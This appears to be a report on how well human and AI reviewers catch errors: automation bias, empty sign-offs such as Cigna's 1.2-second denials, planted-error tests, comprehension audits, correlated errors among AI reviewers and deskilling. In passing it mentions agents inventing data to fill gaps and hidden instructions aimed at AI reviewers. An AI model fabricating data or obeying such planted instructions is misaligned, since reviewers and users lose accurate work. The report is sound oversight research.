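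Having both people and AI review all the code would catch more bugs, but it doesn't seem to solve the shortage of time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. If a company can't hire enough reviewers, some code will get only a glance or no human review. It is surely better for the company to choose that code deliberately than to leave the choice to tired reviewers.

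Software also has protections that many other fields lack. Developers can release a change to a few users first, watch what happens and undo it within minutes. A missed bug in a small change to a website may therefore do little harm, but if a bug exposes private data, reverting the change won't undo the exposure.

Houck gives the most practical reply, that teams have caused much of the overload themselves. Long before AI agents, researchers recommended small changes, clear descriptions and automated checks before human review. Yet in a 2016 Microsoft study, only 26% of developers said they always wrote a detailed description. A team that asks its agents for smaller, better-explained changes might be able to keep reading much more of its code. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues favoured similar remedies, such as making authors check their work before submitting it and giving reviewers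 better support.

Another reply is that counting bugs undervalues human reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, though worse at catching severe bugs. Maintenance problems rarely cause a revert within two weeks, so a company that automates review could lose this benefit long before the loss appears in its figures. People also develop skills and learn how the system works through review. According to Houck, Adams and colleagues' own team at Meta recognises that automation could weaken this learning.

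These replies are stronger against StrongDM's blanket ban than against systems like Meta's and Intercom's. They give little reason for a person to read every line of a small, easily reversed change that has passed several automated checks, but they do support having people keep reviewing what the code is for, how it fits into the rest of the system and what would happen if it failed. Many developers already work this way. Of those Newman and colleagues surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward questions such as design and intent. But 44% also said that code authors now discuss the design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. For many changes, the review may therefore be the first time anyone besides the author considers whether the design makes sense.

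## Keeping human sign-off from becoming a formality

When AI does most of the checking, organisations often keep a person at the end to approve the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. This approval is a safeguard only if the person would notice a bad result and stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, makes that less likely. Errors may also be too rare to hold the person's attention, and the person may have too little time for each case or may know it only from the AI's own report.

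### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

A clear example of an empty sign-off predates today's AI agents. The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justified the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed a denial. According to internal records from 2022 obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records.

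Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. In its fuller reply, the company says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care. It also says that the software only matches codes, without AI, and that medical directors do review the mismatches, but the reply gives no figure for how long they spend. Several lawsuits followed, and in one Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

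The code matching may have been right nearly every time, in which case the doctors had little to add. But Cigna couldn't reliably tell from appeals, because it expected only 5% of patients to file one. If one in ten denials had been wrong, Cigna would have wrongly denied 30,000 claims in two months, and at the expected rate patients would have appealed only 1,500 of them.

### Seventy-two seconds a file

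An ordinary workload can also leave too little time. Someone who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. That is enough for some work. The MASAI researchers assumed that radiologists read screening examinations at the same rate, 50 an hour. But a person who reads 250 words a minute gets through only 300 words in 72 seconds, which might cover the AI's summary of an insurance claim but not the policy, receipts and letters behind it.

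In the earlier insurance example, a proper review took 12 minutes, so one person can review 40 files a day and 400 files need ten people. If a company has only one reviewer, that person can sign all 400 in a day only by not reviewing them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repeated requests for approval tire people until they approve by reflex, and that this can go on unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong.

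### Bainbridge's ironies

More time helps less if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes factories and aircraft in which a computer ran the equipment and a person watched for faults. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, including noticing when the automation had failed. The operator then had to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal ones, after losing the daily practice that maintains that skill.

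Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She also argued that even an attentive person faces "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people. That person has no sound basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept.

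Reviewing files is easier than watching a control panel, because a file doesn't change while the reviewer reads it and the reviewer can look things up. But errors may be just as rare. If 1% of the 400 daily files are faulty and an AI reviewer has already caught 85% of those, the human reviewer will see about three faulty files a week among 2,000, and will probably never hear about any they miss.

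Skimming may even be sensible under these conditions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial brief in which checking every line takes 27 minutes and an error that gets out wastes ten hours. A full check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. With the figures used earlier for triage, reading a file was worthwhile only if its chance of an error was above 1.5%, and here it is 0.15%. A company that asks for careful reading of such files is asking for work that its own figures don't justify, and reviewers may sign without doing it.

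### What people do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

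These drops somewhat overstate the harm from bad advice, because the higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions and so include the help that good advice gave. The AI was also imaginary, and users might fairly quickly stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of images.

Warnings and training don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians,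 the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The effect can be much smaller when the errors are the AI's own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and did worse than without AI, though some of the other 108 were probably cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

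Experiments in which people oversee agents are closer to this report's subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agents' outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but they were no more accurate.

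Reviewers may miss agents' errors partly because the output contains no evidence of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch these errors by reviewing outputs alone, which fits the earlier cases in which agents invented data to fill a gap. However, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so their error rates may not apply to people doing their normal jobs.

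### What people do with good advice

Teaching reviewers to distrust AI could easily make things worse, because people also reject correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with links to its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened to each kind of answer:

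| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so it did better alone than the physicians did with its help. The physicians kept their own wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right and gave up a right answer 17 times, so too little trust was the more common mistake in this test. Giving up a correct diagnosis may be more harmful, though, because only that mistake leaves the patient worse off than without AI. The test also used exam questions, which suit AI better than real patients do.

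Other evidence suggests that doctors leave good advice unused. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in a 2024 trial that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians were more likely to give up a right answer when CORA's sources seemed to support a wrong one. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. Still, many companies are counting on citations to make AI reports easier to check, and these physicians seem to have stopped checking because a citation looked relevant.

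### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that they have to look at the case itself. This hasn't fully protected against deferring to the AI. Everyone in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up right answers in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first reduced that number. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with AI was not clearly better than AI alone.

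Reviewers can also reassess a case without really re-examining it. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reassessed mammograms with AI, some kept their rating but became more confident in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so its agreement may have reassured them without making them re-examine the images.

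The better reason for recording a first judgement is that the organisation can measure how often the reviewer and the AI disagree before either has influenced the other, and have a third person settle who was right. Forming that judgement takes as long as a full review, but the reviewer with 400 files could do it for a random 20 in four hours, which leaves half the day for the rest.

### Planting errors

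An organisation can measure attention more directly by putting files with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Scientific referees have done poorly on this kind of test even without AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 referees caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions didn't follow from the results. In another trial, 522 referees caught an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training helped only modestly. A company that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of errors should probably test them this way.

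With two planted files a day among the 400, a reviewer would see 50 in five weeks. A reviewer who caught 35 of them would have a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. That interval is too wide to rank good reviewers, but the company could quickly identify a reviewer who approves everything. If a reviewer caught none of the first ten planted files, the company could be 95% confident that their true catch rate was below 26%.

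The planted errors need to resemble the ones the AI reviewer misses, because those are left for the human reviewer to find. Obvious mistakes would make the human reviewer look better than they are. The company also has to remove the planted files before anyone acts on them.

Engineers often suggested keeping operators alert by giving them more to notice, but Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company that plants errors can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it does so and revealing each error after they decide.

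Planting errors can also change how carefully reviewers work, which is what it is meant to measure. Two planted files a day would more than quadruple the number of faulty files that this reviewer sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a higher share of cancers in a reading list shifts radiologists' threshold for calling something suspicious without their noticing. Reviewers may therefore be more alert during planting than before it. That would help if the company keeps planting errors permanently, but a one-month test could lead it to overestimate how many errors its reviewers normally catch. The trials with referees measured how many errors people caught, not whether regular planting keeps them attentive for years.

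### Limits, written reasons and override rates

The case for limiting how many cases a reviewer handles each day rests mainly on the capacity calculation and the research on attention. The company should time some careful reviews and base the limit on them. At 12 minutes per file, the limit would be 40 files in an eight-hour day. A limit doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a company that does this while limiting the workload is giving its reviewers mixed instructions.

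Requiring a written reason for each approval doesn't ensure careful review, because a reviewer can type "consistent with policy" 400 times or paste the AI's explanation. Bainbridge noted a similar problem with the logs that plants traditionally made operators keep to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reason would be harder to fake if it had to mention something in the original documents that the AI's summary left out. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that reasons help mainly if somebody reads them and asks questions.

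Override rates, meaning how often the reviewer reverses the AI, are easy to track but also easy to misread. A rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking its work, and silent approvals in software are ambiguous in the same way. A higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose the AI passes 1,000 files, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer who stops 15 faulty files and five good ones has an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who stops 20 files at random has the same rate but would catch fewer than one faulty file on average. *Looks Fine to Me* similarly concludes that neither activity nor confidence nor a correct final result is enough to show that someone is really overseeing an agent.

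Chanda and colleagues' method is more informative because it separates the two kinds of override. Their physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Reviewers' rates can be calculated only from cases with known answers, which planted errors and audited files can supply. Even without known answers, a sudden change in one reviewer's override rate is a good reason to look at their recent files.

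### Comprehension audits

These remedies apply to individual files. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a test of whether the people responsible for a larger piece of work understand it at all. They had AI companies in mind, where agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments. They quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another produced.

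In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and study it before telling the people responsible. The meeting follows too soon for those people to learn what they didn't already know. For up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. Nobody has to explain why a model's internals work as they do, since the field as a whole doesn't know.

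The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team has fixed what the auditors found lacking. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, which is meant to remove the incentive to bluff.

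The auditors would check only a sample. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, but 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also audit work that shows signs of inattention, such as very short reviews, though they note that such signs prove nothing by themselves.

This proposal has no trial results, and it lists "lack of real-world experience" among its limitations. It outlines a three-month pilot of 22 audits that would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, excluding auditor training. A failure in the pilot would not oblige the company to stop anything. The pilot would show whether auditors agree with one another and what the process costs. But if auditors found few gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood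 their work or that the audit was bad at detecting ignorance.

A team could also pass the audit and still miss errors, because people can understand how a system works without noticing a wrong line in it. The audit would therefore need to run alongside planted errors. It also takes far too long for small decisions. Bodkin and colleagues leave its use outside AI research to future work, but an insurer could try a ten-minute version. A supervisor would hide the AI's summary and ask a claims handler why a claim approved that morning met the terms of the policy.

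## Errors that AI reviewers share and authors who write for them

A company can measure an AI reviewer's catch rate correctly and still misjudge what will happen when that AI replaces all its experts. Suppose twenty claim files contain the same unfamiliar fraud and go to twenty different handlers, each with a 20% chance of recognising it. If their chances are independent, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) that at least one handler notices and can warn the others. An AI that doesn't recognise the fraud will pass all twenty files, and the company may never learn about it. The AI could still have the higher catch rate overall if it finds more of the familiar errors.

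### When two reviewers miss the same error

An obvious remedy is to add another AI reviewer, but it may have the same blind spots. Correlated errors are errors that two reviewers tend to make on the same cases, so that the second adds less than it seems to. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁m₂ is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent. The other term adds the effect of the correlation between their misses, r, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

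The triage example had 400 errors and an AI reviewer that missed 15% of them, or 60. For two such reviewers, the formula gives 9 + 51r errors that both miss:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 |

Each expert in that example missed more errors than either AI did, at 20%, or 80 errors. But if two experts miss errors independently, only 16 errors get past both, compared with 40 for two AIs with a correlation of 0.6. Replacing both experts with the AIs would then more than double the number of errors that get through. Experts' misses are correlated too, since some errors are hard for everyone. In this example, the two experts together still miss fewer errors than the two AIs as long as the experts' correlation is below about 0.37.

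A second AI can still be worth having. It costs $10,000 in the example, and each additional error it catches saves $5,000. If the two AIs' false flags are independent, the second one would save about $50,000 at a correlation of 0.4 and roughly break even at 0.6.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

Two studies found a correlation of about 0.4 between different models' errors, though neither tested long documents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's calculation, the nine models were worth about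 2.2 independent voters, and adding more models like them could not raise this above about 2.6. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models from different companies to judge short factual claims. Their misses correlated at 0.40 for claims with a false number and 0.37 for claims with a false name. Among false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three models accepted the same claim 3 to 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When the models also received a trusted reference text, at least one of them caught each of these claims. Giving AI reviewers the original documents may therefore help more than adding another model, although few real files come with a text that contains the answer.

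A person and an AI may share fewer blind spots than two AIs do. The catch rates that Yang and colleagues measured on public code imply a correlation of about 0.17 between the best agent's misses and those of human reviewers. At that level, an expert and an AI in the triage example would miss about 22 of the same errors, compared with 29 for two AIs with a correlation of 0.4. The correlation estimate comes from a single set of bugs, which was built so that people had caught half of them.

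Using different models does help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Running the same model three times found nothing extra. The best system caught 71 errors, but eleven systems together caught 93. A commercial tool called Refine.ink caught only 57 by itself, yet it added more to the best model's catches than any other system did. An organisation choosing a second reviewer should therefore look at what it adds, which its own catch rate doesn't show. (Refine.ink also cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for the best model.)

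All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement in one paper that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. If the systems had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all eleven would have been about 0.015. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and tested no human reviewers, so we don't know how many of the seven a person would have caught.

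Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found smaller gains across eight scientific fields. The best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. All six missed about 17% of the errors, compared with less than 1% if their misses had been independent. A few of those may not have been real errors, since a manual check of 40 found two that weren't errors and five that were ambiguous.

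These two tests counted an error as caught if any system reported it. Using that rule in practice means also accepting every system's false flags, which neither test measured. Requiring a majority removes some false flags, but it also discards real errors that only one model caught. A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

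The benefit of mixing models could also shrink as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The correlation depends on the task. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

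### What repeated comments can show

Most studies of scientific reviews measure how much the comments overlap, which doesn't by itself prove that the reviewers miss the same errors. Two perfect reviewers would report the same errors and miss none. But if each reviewer catches a fixed number of errors, every additional error that both catch means one more that both miss. Suppose there are 100 errors and each reviewer catches 60. If both catch 40 of the same errors, there are 20 that neither catches. If the overlap rises to 50, there are 30 that neither catches.

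In their study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of these pairs of criticisms, and two human reviewers in 3%. This exaggerates the difference, because the human reviews were about twice as long, which lowers the match rate. Two identical four-point reviews would match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical nine-point reviews would match in 9 of 81 (11%).

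Another result from the same study is better evidence that AI reviewers miss the same points. On average, one AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that the study's scientists had judged correct, significant and well evidenced, and three AI reviewers together raised 59%. If they had missed points independently, three would have raised about 74%. Some of the points they missed may have been hard for any other reviewer, human or AI, to notice.

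Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how similar the text of reviews was. They used 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had classified as fully AI-generated. On a scale where identical texts score 1, reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if AI had written them and 0.467 otherwise. That gap is very small and reflects wording as well as content. The gap was larger when the researchers generated AI reviews for 60 papers and compared reviews of the same paper. The AI reviews scored 0.882 and the human ones 0.811, partly because the AI reviews repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

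In *Twice-Told Critiques* (November 2026), Gusev separated content from wording by having a language model list the problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. Between pairs of ICLR reviews, the share of problems on the shorter list that also appeared on the other rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews still raised about seven problems each, but a third review added 5.46 new ones in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026. Despite the greater overlap, authors with three reviews lost only about one distinct problem in twenty.

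AI use seems to account for part of this rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model rewrite human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, so style explains little of that gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector may have missed some AI use, or reviewers may have changed for other reasons. Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the increase. The study also didn't judge whether the repeated criticisms were right, so some of the increase may come from reviewers agreeing more about real flaws.

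### Writing for the reviewer

Authors can learn what an AI reviewer rewards. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of 60 papers and an AI review of each, and had it rewrite the papers without new experiments or human supervision. On a scale from 1 to 10, AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average across 24 combinations of prompts and models. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as using "robust" and "consistent" more often, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support. Conferences forbid authors from hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in a paper, but many let them use AI to improve their writing, so a rewrite like this may not break any rules.

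An increase of 0.45 points would change the outcome only for papers near the borderline. Some of the increase may be deserved, because clearer writing helps readers. The rewrites contained no new results, so they can't have improved the underlying research. Blind human ratings of both versions would show whether people also found the rewrites better.

Authors are more tempted to write for a fixed, cheap AI reviewer than for a changing panel of people, because they can test drafts on it before submitting. Suppose each version of an unsound paper has an independent 10% chance of passing, and writing and checking a version costs a dollar. An author who spends $20 on 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding one that passes, and can then submit it to the same AI. With human reviewers, the author doesn't know who will read the paper, can't test it on them first, and may wait months for a verdict.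 A trick that pleases one referee may also annoy the next. Authors can share a trick that works on a fixed AI, and it will keep working until the journal changes its system.

This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. In Cho and Sun's workflow, for example, repeated attempts seemed to get more wrong answers past the checking model. The reward for finding a weakness in a tool also grows as more organisations use it. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process.

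A journal could keep its prompt secret or rotate its models. This probably helps, but Baumann and colleagues' simple method raised scores from all three reviewing models they tried. Checks against evidence that the author can't rewrite should hold up better. For example, an insurer's AI can use weather records to check whether the storm described in a claim happened.

### Consistency and unusual work

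Defenders of AI review can reply that human panels share biases too, because experts in a field have often had the same training and admire the same work. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of what the other had accepted. It seems fairer to authors if the result doesn't depend on which reviewer they get. If someone discovers a bias in an AI reviewer, the organisation can correct it for every file at once, which is impossible with thousands of referees.

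Baumann and colleagues answer that people's errors differ and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews, while errors that models share do not. That is a good argument for panels, but it doesn't apply to the many files that only one expert reads. For those, variety among experts helps mainly across files, as in the fraud example, or when someone gets another chance.

Suppose a sound but unusual paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at any journal with human reviewers. An author who is willing to try four journals has a 76% chance of getting it accepted. If all four use the same AI and it rejects the paper, the author has no chance. But an unsound paper with the same 30% chance at each journal would also get in 76% of the time, so inconsistency helps bad work as well. Variety among reviewers is therefore more valuable when wrongly rejecting something does more harm than wrongly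 approving it, and consistency is more valuable in the opposite case.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a simulated job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of people would get no interview. That share was about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, and it would be 75% if all the firms used the same one. Using different models therefore restores only part of the variety in the firms' choices. These figures don't measure how many people the models excluded wrongly, because firms that judged well would also agree about unsuitable applicants.

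The evidence that AI reviewers harm unusual research is indirect. Baumann and colleagues found that the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals, and they fear that authors will converge on whatever style the AI favors. This result covers the text of abstracts and introductions, so it doesn't show that any original idea was lost. Nguyen and colleagues give a more direct reason for concern. In their comparison of human and AI comments on 70 papers, people wrote only 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, including its novelty. Without human reviewers, an author with an unusual idea would get much less discussion of whether the idea is good.

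The loss of variety could also worsen if AI-written reviews are used to train new AI reviewers. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on them gave a narrower range of ratings and wrote more similar reviews. Better design can recover some of the variety. On one measure of diversity, the multi-agent system in *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models specially trained to write reviews.

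An organisation needs reviewers that catch errors the others miss, and it can count those catches by planting errors in a set of files and running every reviewer on them. More variety doesn't necessarily make reviews better, since a reviewer that raised objections at random would also add variety.

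## How experts gain and keep skill when AI does the reviewing

An organisation that hands its reviews to AI still needs people who can find errors without it. They grade the AI's answers, audit the files it passes and decide the cases where its confidence is low. If these people get worse at finding errors, an audit needs more clean files to support the same conclusion. The earlier audit required about 370 if experts noticed 80% of errors, but would require about 500 if they noticed only 60%. An organisation unaware of the decline will stop at 370 and trust its AI too much.

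Some people lack this ability because they lost it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Others never gained it because AI was already doing the work when they started. An organisation can detect deskilling within months by comparing experts' results with their earlier ones. Beginners have no earlier results, so their failure to learn may go unnoticed until the current experts retire.

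### What juniors learn from routine work

Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives the example of investment banking. Filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but noticing an anomaly that following the procedure would not reveal takes judgement. Juniors acquire this judgement by doing the standard part and seeing what a senior does with it.

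Other professions work in much the same way. A junior lawyer marks the unusual clauses in a contract, and a senior lawyer crosses out half the marks and adds one the junior missed. An audit trainee compares invoices with the accounts and learns from the manager's questions which mismatches are mistakes and which suggest fraud. A trainee radiologist drafts a report on a scan, and a specialist corrects it.

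There is some evidence that junior software engineers learn from contact with senior colleagues. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked near experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, which suggests that other employers valued what they had learned.

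Juniors need to attempt the work and have someone correct it. If AI writes the first draft, they lose the chance to try it themselves. They still get corrections if AI does the review, but a senior no longer sees their mistakes or shows them how to weigh one problem against another.

### Did colonoscopists get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

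Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

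The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed at the time could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no data on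 how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the season as another possible explanation.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. But a change in the patients that reduced detection both with and without AI would also explain the low figure.

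Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an odd explanation. These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they still did 47% of their later examinations without AI. It seems more likely that they had become less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to test this.

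### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the conflicting results come from overlapping research teams.

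| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

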